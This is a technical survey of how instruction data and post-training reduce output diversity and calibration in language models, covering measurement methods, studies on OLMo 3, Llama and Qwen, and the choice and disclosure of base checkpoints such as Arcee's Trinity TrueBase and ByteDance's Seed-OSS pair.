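A model that simulates fewer kinds of speaker should give less varied answers, and a tester can measure that variety without identifying any speaker. How consistently a model gives the same answer can also serve as a measure of its confidence, which is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Studies mostly find that chat models give less varied answers and are less well calibrated than their base models. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether instruction data in pretraining has the same effect.

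### Entropy over repeated answers

The simplest diversity measure needs one prompt and many samples. The tester asks the same question repeatedly at temperature 1, finds the share pₖ of samples that give each answer k, and calculates the entropy in bits:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose the question asks for a number from 1 to 10. If the model gives every number equally often, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If it says 7 in 80% of samples and spreads the rest evenly, each of the other nine numbers has a share of about 2.2%, and

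H = −0.8·log₂ 0.8 − 9·0.0222·log₂ 0.0222 ≈ 0.26 + 1.10 = 1.36 bits

The effective number of answers, 2ᴴ, is 10 for the first model and about 2.6 for the second. Counting distinct answers would not show this difference, because 200 samples from the second model would usually include all ten numbers.

Small samples make entropy look too low. With 16 samples, a model that picks every number with equal probability would average only about 2.84 bits, since some numbers come up several times and others not at all. Each checkpoint therefore needs the same number of samples, preferably a few hundred. Lowering the temperature also reduces entropy. A model that outputs 7 in 20% of samples at temperature 1, with the rest spread evenly, would output it in about 30% at temperature 0.6.

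Researchers also measure entropy over tokens. They give the model a text, calculate the entropy of its next-token probabilities at each position, and take the average. This needs no sampling, but it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs.

### Counting distinct meanings

To measure how much a model's responses vary in meaning, the tester groups them by meaning before calculating the entropy. For mathematics, comparing final answers can be enough. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two Qwen2.5 models and grouped them by final answer. Entropy fell after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. The training therefore did more than remove wrong answers, and on hard questions it often concentrated the responses on one wrong answer.

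Stories and opinions have no final answer to compare. The Vendi Score handles them by measuring how similar the samples are to each other. The tester converts n outputs into vectors, puts the similarity of every pair into a table, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues λᵢ, which sum to one. The score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of distinct outputs in a sample of n. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix, whose entries are the similarities between the outputs' embedding vectors, each divided by n. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 outputs. The score depends on the embedding model, which may produce nearly the same vector for two stories about lighthouses even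 if one is a comedy.

### Calibration error

Expected calibration error compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts n answered questions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n)·|accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of questions in bin b. In this invented example, the error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, or 10 percentage points:

| Questions in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
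|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 60 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| 40 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

A model can have a low calibration error and still answer many questions wrong. A model that is 60% confident on every question and right on 60% of them has an error of zero, though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The choice of bins can also change the result, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

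For multiple-choice questions, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea to free-form answers. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples are Paris in some form, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence. The researchers used a smoothed version of calibration error that doesn't depend on fixed bins.

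### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks require unpredictable output. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion weights. Meta made one, and the other three came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred and rejected responses, and reinforcement learning.

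The researchers asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. Their answers deviated from an even spread by roughly ten or more times as much as the base models' answers did. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer. People favour 7 too when picking a random number, so a model that reproduces human text faithfully should share some of that bias. Without a comparison model, it is unclear whether the base models' preference came from human text or from chatbot answers.

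When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models came closer to an even spread than the base model, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet this was the most common result for every post-trained model. The base model most often repeated three numbers, as a random generator does. Entropy calculated from the pooled numbers would not show this pattern.

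In rock-paper-scissors, the models played an opponent that could see their probabilities and chose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table shows each 70-billion-parameter model's win percentage minus its loss percentage, with the result of perfectly random play for comparison.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
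|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, preferred and rejected responses | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The supervised version was the closest to the base model in both games. This result is the most relevant to pretraining because about 1% of OLMo 3's mid-training mix came from Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The 45-point drop in hide-and-seek shows that such data can make a model more predictable without reinforcement learning, at least when no other text dilutes it.

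West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, in which human judges compared poems by the base model and two chat models. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and it won overall preference on only one. This evidence is suggestive at best, since each model had only five poems per topic. Still, it shows why developers might reduce originality unintentionally, because the judges' overall preferences matched pleasantness rather than originality.

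### Diversity through the stages of OLMo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed study of where diversity disappears. It tested 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics and creative writing, and measured the average distance in meaning between 16 outputs per prompt. The checkpoints come from three post-training routes that start from the same base model. Think trains the model to reason before answering, Instruct trains it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

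| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preferred and rejected responses | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different outputs a set contains, averaged about 3.4 for 16 outputs from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from the finished chat models. On creative writing, the Think model's variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who counted only different phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

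The researchers link the steep fall in Think's diversity to its training data, which consisted of reasoning and answers from two models. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint but used responses from more sources, and diversity rose from 38% to 62% of the base level. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment, in which models with 2.5 billion weights wrote less varied stories after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a narrower set of stories. The variety of the instruction data in a pretraining mix may therefore matter as much as its volume.

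Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the fall remained when they compared only correct outputs:

- On IFEval, 83% of the fall remained, so the model was mostly giving fewer kinds of acceptable response.
- On mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained.
- On MBPP, 38% remained.
- On HumanEval, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety was in wrong programs.

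Removing varied mistakes helps someone who samples one answer more than someone who samples many. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model also had much less room to improve, since it was right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

The study has two limitations as evidence about pretraining. First, the researchers sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although OLMo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Its outputs would be more diverse at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified. Second, the measurements start after mid-training, so the table would not show any diversity the model had already lost to instruction data and reasoning traces.

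### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did much to spread the view that base models are calibrated and chat models are not. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models predict the next token with appropriate confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites it for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback can harm calibration by collapsing the range of outputs. In that paper's own comparison of Llama 2 models, the base version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

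*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), an early study of open models, also found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps usually made it worse. Calibration suffered most with Alpaca, a dataset with many instructions of similar form and content. In contrast, longer pretraining on large and varied text had improved calibration.

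Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most likely answer on those questions. Next-token training should make such a simple change, provided the model can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. When the model has to reason its way to an answer, it usually can't tell this in advance, so the theory doesn't predict calibration.

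The results of more than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly matched the theory. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on math problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up far less than 100% of the samples. Many chat models were overconfident.

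The comparison within one model family is more informative about instruction data. Mistral 7B stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but its calibration became much worse after further training on preferred and rejected responses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast in a Qwen3 model trained with each method on identical data. This suggests that the training objective is the main cause of the worse calibration. Pretraining on instruction data uses the same objective as supervised fine-tuning, which did little harm.

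Qwen's base models are also some evidence that instruction data doesn't ruin calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were generally well calibrated, and the ones they tested included Qwen2.5 models, whose developers had added question-answer data to pretraining. But nobody knows how well calibrated those models would have been without that data. The theory also predicts calibration only on text like the training data. If a chat model wrote the answers in a mid-training mix, next-token training will match the base model's confidence to how often the chat model gave each answer, including the wrong ones.

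### Variation in style

Diversity among answers to one prompt is different from the ability to write in many styles, which *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* measures. The researchers gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared each continuation with the real one. They scored English texts on six dimensions, such as narrative against non-narrative, using 67 grammatical and lexical features. They divided each model's average shift from the human continuations by the normal variation between the two halves of a human text.

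The researchers compared davinci-002, their relatively clean base model, to steel made before atomic testing, which scientists value because it isn't contaminated. Its results were good and did not differ strongly between genres, although its average shift was statistically significant on three of the six dimensions. The best model was the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. A clean corpus is therefore not necessary for good imitation of style, at least in a very large model.

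The Czech results were much worse. Neither davinci-002 nor Llama produced usable text, and the best score came from a chat model, Claude 3 Opus. The researchers concluded that no truly functional base model exists for Czech. Someone who needs varied Czech text may do better with a capable chat model than with the cleanest available base model.

The benchmark compares averages, so a model could score well while writing texts that are too similar. Base models continued the text without an instruction, while chat models needed one, and this difference in prompts may explain some of the gap between them.

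*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four pairs of base and chat models and reports no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence from base to chat. Measured divergence still rose in three of the four pairs, by as much as 1,194% for OLMo 1B. These results are too few and too uneven to support the paper's conclusion that alignment training doesn't worsen divergence.

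### What the base–chat comparisons leave open

None of these comparisons shows what instruction data does during pretraining. A chat model has usually been through several kinds of training, some of which have no counterpart in mid-training. Even supervised fine-tuning differs, because its instruction data isn't mixed with ordinary pretraining text. Base and chat models often get different prompts too. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which samples successive stages of OLMo 2 7B, gives the base model the raw prompt and the later checkpoints their chat template. Karouzos and colleagues cite research in which chat templates themselves reduced diversity.

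A comparison of checkpoints from before and after mid-training avoids the later stages of post-training but has its own problem. Lower token entropy may simply mean that the model has learned to predict the text better. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that in a fully trained model, average entropy equals average loss on the training data. To see why, let zⱼ be the model's score for token j, so that its probability is pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Z. Then

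entropy = log Z − Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ

loss = log Z − z_actual

where z_actual is the score of the token that really came next. Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 makes the model a little more or less confident. If training has finished its work, neither change can reduce the average loss. This is true only if Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ and z_actual are equal on average, which makes the average entropy and loss equal too.

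Zucchet and Linderman found that this held closely for OLMo 2 and Pythia models. Larger models had lower loss and therefore lower entropy, which can be explained without instruction data. Lowering the learning rate during annealing also usually reduces the loss, so it should reduce entropy by about the same amount even if the training text doesn't change.

Loss on human text helps show whether a drop in entropy reflects a better fit or a narrower model. If loss falls too, the model has probably learned more about the text, but if loss rises, the model has become overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found lower entropy with higher loss after instruction tuning, and also after lowering the sampling temperature of an unchanged model.

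This test covers only text that people wrote. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that text generated by OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models was consistently less varied than their training data. This finding doesn't contradict Zucchet and Linderman, because small errors can build up when a model continues its own text. Pythia and GPT-Neo learned from text that predates ChatGPT, so lower diversity than the training data isn't by itself a sign of chatbot data.

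### A comparison that would separate the causes

Separating these effects requires several continuations of one training run. The researcher starts from a checkpoint saved before mid-training and trains four copies on the same number of tokens. Two copies train on a mix that includes instruction data. For the other two, the researcher replaces the instruction data with an equal amount of ordinary text from the rest of the mix. Within each pair, one copy keeps a constant learning rate and the other follows the normal schedule down to zero. Everything else stays the same, including the batch size and the order of the shared documents.

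The results might look like this invented example. Loss and entropy are in bits per token, measured on forum posts that none of the copies trained on. The last column is the effective number of meanings among 50 continuations of an open-ended prompt.

| Instruction data | Learning rate | Loss | Entropy | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Constant | 3.50 | 3.50 | 12 |
| No | Falls to zero | 3.40 | 3.40 | 11 |
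| Yes | Constant | 3.54 | 3.41 | 8 |
| Yes | Falls to zero | 3.45 | 3.27 | 7 |

Without instruction data, annealing lowers loss and entropy by 0.10 bits each, so the model fits the posts better. Adding instruction data to the annealing lowers entropy by another 0.13 bits but raises loss by 0.05, so the model's predictions narrow without becoming more accurate. Comparing only the unannealed model with the one annealed on instruction data would wrongly attribute the whole 0.23-bit fall in entropy to instruction data.

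All four copies should get the same prompts at temperature 1, with no chat template. The prompts should include both plain requests and the openings of ordinary documents, because instruction data might make the model's replies to requests less varied without affecting its fiction. Calibration needs a separate set of questions, written after the data cutoff. Repeating each run with a different data order would show how much the results vary by chance. A fifth copy, trained on the same instruction data rewritten as plain prose, would help separate the effect of the request-and-response form from that of the content.

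*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested part of this design on a small scale by continuing a SmolLM3 3B checkpoint for 2,000 steps with and without a falling learning rate. It measured a property other than output entropy. The researchers suspected that 2,000 steps were too few and that their switch to another web corpus had disturbed the result. A matched comparison should therefore use the run's original data and last as long as a real mid-training stage, which would take a lot of compute.

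The OLMo 3 team trained two trial models, one with instruction data and reasoning traces and one without, that are similar to the annealed pair. The team reported their benchmark scores but not their diversity or calibration. If the team still has these models, sampling from them would take far less compute than training new ones.

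## Choosing, building and releasing a checkpoint without instruction data

Few researchers can afford to train a baseline without instruction data, so most have to choose from models that developers have already released. They can use an older model, a model trained only on old text, an intermediate checkpoint of a newer model, or a chat model that someone has tuned back towards plain text. By its developer's description, the closest match is Trinity-Large-TrueBase, which Arcee AI published in January 2026 as a base model without instruction data. But Arcee's technical report suggests that even this checkpoint was trained on a great many question-answer pairs.

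### Older models and models of older text

Pythia and LLaMA 1 were trained on text that predates ChatGPT, so they are good controls for simple behaviour such as refusals. They are too weak to substitute well for a modern base model, and an experiment on long reasoning would mostly measure what they can't do.

Another option is to train a new model on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a "vintage" language model, one trained only on historical documents. According to talkie-lm's model card, *talkie-1930-13b-base* has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. By the usual estimate of 6 × weights × tokens, the training took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 2 7B.

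Talkie's corpus excludes help forums, FAQ pages and chatbot output, but it still contains text that can be turned into requests and responses. Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026) notes that the developers made a chat version by fine-tuning on instruction-response pairs that they extracted from reference works of the period. The base version could help show where the Assistant comes from. If its activations contained something like the Assistant Axis, neither chatbots nor the web could be the source. Talkie can't replace a modern base model in a comparison that involves code or recent facts. The developers had not released the training data by late April 2026, so outsiders could not search it for misdated scans or modern introductions to old books.

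### Checkpoints from before annealing

For most experiments, an intermediate checkpoint of a recent model is the better choice. The most useful one is usually the last one saved before the learning rate is lowered, because developers tend to add instruction data around then and the model has already had most of its training. OLMo 3 is the best-documented case because its training data is public.

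The label "pre-anneal" describes the learning rate and does not guarantee anything about the training data. Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* card describes a model with 26 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. Arcee saved it after 8.8 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was still at its peak. The model had not yet trained on the final data mix, which was rich in mathematics and code, but Arcee warns that it had already trained on "significant amounts of such data".

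*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) divides Trinity Mini's 10 trillion tokens into phases of 7, 1.8 and 1.2 trillion. The checkpoint, at 8.8 trillion tokens, therefore comes from the end of the second phase, after the developers had already shifted the mix towards mathematics and code once. The model card doesn't mention instruction data, so a user who needs a model trained without any can't assume this one qualifies. Checkpoints from before mid-training also call for caution, since Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is one and could recite most of HumanEval.

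A pre-anneal checkpoint is also less finished. Arcee says annealed models are typically better starting points for fine-tuning, and recommends pre-anneal checkpoints for studying pretraining itself.

### Chat models tuned back towards plain text

When a developer releases only a chat model, a researcher can fine-tune it on ordinary web pages until it continues documents again, but this is the weakest option. Training changes a model only where the change lowers the loss on the training text, so training on web pages should do little to alter anything that operates only in conversations. For example, web pages almost never contain a chat template's markers, so features that respond to those markers would probably stay largely intact.

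A tester can check for remaining assistant behavior by putting a request back into the original template. If the behavior returns at once, the tuning has hidden it rather than removed it. The coin-toss test can reveal subtler traces of the assistant's preferences. Passing both tests would not show that the tuning had restored the original base model, because that would require a comparison with the original, which is missing.

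People also tune base models away from assistant habits. *Qwen3.5 9B Base Interiority* (2026) calls Qwen3.5-9B-Base "too assistant-pilled" and describes training it on about 120 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The pairs encouraged the model to consider its own inner life and discouraged disclaimers. There were four rounds of training, and one round took a few minutes on a consumer graphics card. The aim was to replace one character with another, not to recover a neutral model. This is an anonymous hobbyist's account of one model, but it suggests that very little data can change a model's manner, so a changed manner is poor evidence that the effects of earlier training are gone.

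| Option | Example | Main advantage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Pythia, LLaMA 1 | No text from ChatGPT | Human questions and answers; low ability |
| Model of older text | talkie | No web text at all | Requests and responses in old books; no modern knowledge |
| Checkpoint from before annealing | OLMo 3, TrueBase | Modern architecture and data, with later checkpoints for comparison | Chatbot output from the web; synthetic text |
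| Chat model tuned back | Made by the researcher | Possible when no base model exists | Refusals, preferences and template features |

### What TrueBase and Base were given

Arcee AI released two base checkpoints from the same training run of Trinity Large, a model with about 398 billion weights, 13 billion of them active for each token. The company's announcement, *Trinity Large*, says it released the extra checkpoint, TrueBase, because most base releases have "some instruction data baked in". The model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, says this checkpoint was taken at 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate began to fall, and lists its instruction data as "None".

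Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* card describes the other checkpoint, Base, as coming after 17 trillion tokens, annealing and context extension (further training on long documents), but "prior to any instruction tuning". Instruction tuning is part of the next step, which produced the chat model in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. The phrase therefore places Base before post-training, which satisfies the stage criterion, but it doesn't describe what pretraining contained.

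In their technical report, Sirovatka and colleagues describe a context-extension mix of about 117 billion tokens in 35.6 million documents. Most of their description concerns long documents, such as PDFs and whole code repositories, but the mix also includes "instruction-style data", namely Flan and datasets for mathematics and code. They added this data to preserve the model's few-shot and instruction-following abilities. They don't say how much of the mix is instruction-style data.

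But the Base card also has the line "Instruction data: None", which conflicts with the technical report. Arcee may count only post-training datasets as instruction data, or someone may have copied the line from the TrueBase card. Copying is plausible because the Base card also lists "No extended-context tuning beyond the 8K pretraining window" as a limitation, even though it elsewhere gives an extended context of 512,000 tokens. The same sentence appears in the TrueBase card, where it is true. CollectionStudio's *Trinity-Large-Base*, a copy of a later version of the Base card, still has both lines. The technical report is the better guide because it names the datasets.

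#### Question-answer pairs in the synthetic text

A less obvious problem with TrueBase is that its training data must have included rewritten web text. Arcee's data partner, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the run, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web documents. One of the methods that Sirovatka and colleagues mention is turning web content into question-answer pairs. TrueBase was trained only on the first phase, but they write that every phase used the same mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later ones.

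The run used 17 trillion of the full mix's 20 trillion tokens. If the rewritten web text was spread evenly, TrueBase trained on about 3.25 trillion tokens of it. Nobody outside the project knows how much of that was questions and answers. If only 1% was, that would be over 30 billion tokens, about five times as much as the instruction sets in OLMo 3's mid-training. But the pairs would be far more diluted and would not come at the end of training, where data seems to have the most effect.

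TrueBase is therefore a clean baseline only if rewritten question-answer pairs count as synthetic text rather than instruction data. "Instruction data: None" probably means that Arcee added no instruction sets. VentureBeat goes further, calling the checkpoint a "clean slate" that companies in regulated industries could use for audits without inheriting a chat model's biases. But language models rewrote a large part of the corpus, and their habits of phrasing and selection may have carried over. An auditor would learn more from the training data than from the checkpoint.

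#### Why the two checkpoints don't isolate instruction data

Base and TrueBase differ in at least five ways besides the instruction sets:

- Base trained on 7 trillion more tokens.
- Its later data contained more mathematics, code and science.
- Arcee lowered the learning rate for most of the weights from 8 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of context extension.
- The longest training inputs grew from 8,192 tokens to about 256,000.
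- Just before the third phase, the developers changed how they mixed documents into batches, which made the loss much steadier from step to step.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has released a pair of models that comes closer to a controlled comparison. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) model card describes two base models with 36 billion weights each, one trained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The company released both because such data "may affect the post-training research". The version with the data is called Seed-OSS-36B-Base, and the version without it has the suffix "-woSyn". The table compares the two pairs. Arcee used MATH-500 and MBPP+, variants of the MATH and MBPP tests in ByteDance's results.

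| Benchmark | TrueBase → Base | Change | Seed-OSS without → with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 → 65.2 | +17.0 | 61.3 → 81.7 | +20.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 → 66.0 | +14.4 | 60.4 → 65.1 | +4.7 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 → 91.4 | +10.9 | 90.3 → 90.8 | +0.5 |
| BBH | 57.8 → 65.7 | +7.9 | 87.2 → 87.7 | +0.5 |
| MBPP | 81.0 → 88.6 | +7.7 | 74.6 → 80.6 | +6.0 |
| MMLU | 78.5 → 82.6 | +4.1 | 84.8 → 84.9 | +0.1 |
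| TriviaQA | 81.0 → 83.3 | +2.3 | 81.9 → 82.1 | +0.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 40.9 → 43.9 | +3.0 | 35.2 → 31.7 | −3.5 |

Trinity's Base improved on every test in the table, while most of the Seed-OSS difference is in hard mathematics and short programs. Instruction data made almost no difference to Seed-OSS on MMLU and TriviaQA, which test knowledge. Trinity's gains on those two tests therefore more likely came from the additional 7 trillion tokens than from instruction data, though this is a guess because the two companies used different data. The GPQA changes are small enough to be noise, since each Trinity score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

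For the Seed-OSS pair, ByteDance doesn't give the amount of instruction data, what replaced it in the other model, or the learning rates. The European Open Source AI Index found no disclosed data sources for the base model. The model described as "without synthetic instruction data" may still have been trained on instructions that people wrote or on other kinds of synthetic text. NVIDIA's *seed oss 36b instruct* page lists a knowledge cut-off of July 2024 for the chat version, so the training data for both base models probably includes plenty of chatbot output. The pair is still among the best choices for a researcher with moderate resources, because the two models have the same size and architecture and each needs only about 72 GB at two bytes per weight.

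### A second branch from 10 trillion tokens

Arcee could isolate the instruction data by returning to the 10-trillion-token checkpoint and training a second branch to 17 trillion without it. Each benchmark gain would then split into two parts:

Base − TrueBase = (control − TrueBase) + (Base − control)

The first bracket is the combined effect of more tokens, a different mix, annealing and longer inputs, and the second is the effect of the instruction data. For example, if the control scored 62.0 on MMLU-Pro, 10.4 points of Base's 14.4-point lead over TrueBase would come from the rest of the training and 4.0 from the instruction data.

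The control should use textbook passages in place of mathematical instructions and source files in place of programming tasks. If ordinary web pages were used instead, the control would also receive less mathematics and code, and the second bracket would include that difference. Everything else should stay the same in both branches, including the point at which the new method of mixing documents begins.

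The branch point is slightly uncertain. Arcee's announcement lists phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, which would put TrueBase exactly at the end of the first phase. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the run sampled the phases in a ratio of 13:4:3, which would put the end of the first phase at about 11 trillion tokens. Outsiders would have to ask Arcee, which can check its logs.

The TrueBase card mentions only a model checkpoint, so an outsider may also lack the running averages of past updates kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. Restarting without those averages may disturb training for a while. Someone who starts from TrueBase should therefore train both branches instead of comparing one with the released Base, which never went through such a restart.

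The researcher must also decide whether to keep the rewritten question-answer pairs in the control. If both branches keep them, the experiment measures only what Flan and similar sets add to a model already trained on question-answer pairs. Removing the pairs from the control after 10 trillion tokens would test the combined effect of the pairs and the instruction sets, but both branches would still have learned from the pairs in the first phase.

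#### The cost

The usual estimate, applied to the active weights only, gives the cost of the second branch as

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The full run took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so the branch would take 41% as much compute. Arcee finished pretraining in 33 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips. At the same speed, the branch would take nearly 14 days, or about 670,000 chip hours. Arcee spent $20 million on the whole effort, including four models, salaries and data, and it seems unlikely to pay for a second branch only to answer a research question.

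A version that takes much less compute may be possible. The technical report mentions instruction sets only in context extension. If they were used nowhere else, Arcee could start from the checkpoint at the end of the third phase and repeat context extension without them. By the same formula, those 117 billion tokens would take about 0.7% of the run's compute, although the formula leaves out attention, which takes more compute as the input gets longer. Only Arcee could do this, because it hasn't released that checkpoint.

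Testing smaller models first makes sense. Training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so two branches with three random seeds each would take less than 1% of the compute used for the large branch. Taking two branches of OLMo 3 7B through a full mid-training stage would take about 1.5%, and the data and code are public. The researcher should use at least two sizes, because an effect at 1 billion weights may shrink in a larger model, as the benefit of annealing on mathematics problems did in Llama 3.

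Researchers have used a similar control for other kinds of mid-training data. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* starts from Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion weights, and trains it further on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave, mixed with ordinary pretraining text. The control branch receives only more ordinary text, called "replay". The other branches vary the order of the synthetic documents and whether they include explicit reasoning. The same design would work for instruction data if the starting model had not already trained on a lot of it.

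### What a release should state

A developer who publishes a base checkpoint can save users much of this investigation with a short statement about the checkpoint's training. The user who asked Qwen about Qwen3.5-9B-Base effectively outlined such a statement. The user listed the possible kinds of training one at a time, and distinguished between supporting a chat template in the vocabulary and training the model to respond to it. The user asked for no proprietary details and said a high-level answer would be enough.

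| What to state | Detail needed | Why users need it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen | The total, and the point in the planned run | Allows comparison at equal compute |
| Learning rate | The peak, the value when saved, and whether it had begun to fall | Separates the effect of annealing from that of new data |
| Instruction data | Sources, number of tokens, and share of each training stage | A tiny share of the run can be a large share of the last stage |
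| Template tokens | Whether they only exist in the vocabulary or also appeared in training text | Affects prompting and model diffing |
| Synthetic text | Amount, the models that wrote it, and whether it includes question-answer pairs | Shows a route that "no instruction data" can hide |
| Data cut-off | The date of the newest text from each main source | Shows whether the model could have read chatbot output |
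| Filtering | Safety filters, and any search for benchmark questions | Helps to explain refusals and surprising scores |
| Related checkpoints | The checkpoint that led to this one, and the chat model made from it | Model diffing needs the direct ancestor |

The TrueBase card covers the first two rows well and answers the third clearly. It omits synthetic text, which the technical report covers, and gives no data cut-off. The cards for Base, Trinity Mini's pre-anneal checkpoint and the Seed-OSS pair also lack a cut-off, and none of the four specifies whether template tokens appeared in the training text.

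Developers who say a checkpoint was trained on no instruction data should always define what they mean by instruction data. For TrueBase, Arcee could write that it added no instruction sets or chat transcripts, but that the corpus included web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and give the number of tokens in those pages. This extra sentence would let users judge whether the checkpoint suited their experiment.

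### Reasons to keep such a checkpoint private

A developer has little to gain from publishing a weaker model beside its best one. TrueBase scores 17 points below Base on MATH-500, and someone comparing models carelessly could report the lower score as Trinity's. A second base model may also confuse customers. A developer can reduce both risks by labelling the checkpoint clearly, as Arcee did.

At two bytes per weight, one copy of TrueBase takes about 796 GB, because every weight has to be stored even though only 13 billion are active at a time. Storing one or two checkpoints of that size is a minor expense, but storing hundreds of intermediate ones would be a burden. Running the model would take more hardware, since it would need at least ten chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights.

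Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason, because comparing checkpoints from before and after mid-training might help a rival work out what went into the data mix. Some developers would also have to admit that they have no suitable checkpoint, because they added instruction data from the start.

Releasing an earlier, weaker checkpoint probably adds little danger if a company already publishes an ordinary base model. A base model may comply with requests that a chat model would refuse, and Arcee warns that TrueBase is "not aligned for safety", but the Base card carries the same warning. A laboratory that keeps its base models private for safety reasons has a better case for withholding the checkpoint, though it can still publish the statement without the weights.

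Demand for checkpoints without instruction data appears to be low. Hugging Face counted 214 downloads in a month for the Seed-OSS model without instruction data and 61 for Trinity Mini's pre-anneal checkpoint. People who build assistants may well prefer base models trained with instruction data. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a chat model built on Seed-OSS-36B-Base, the version with instruction data. But download counts are a poor measure of research value, since one download can support many experiments.

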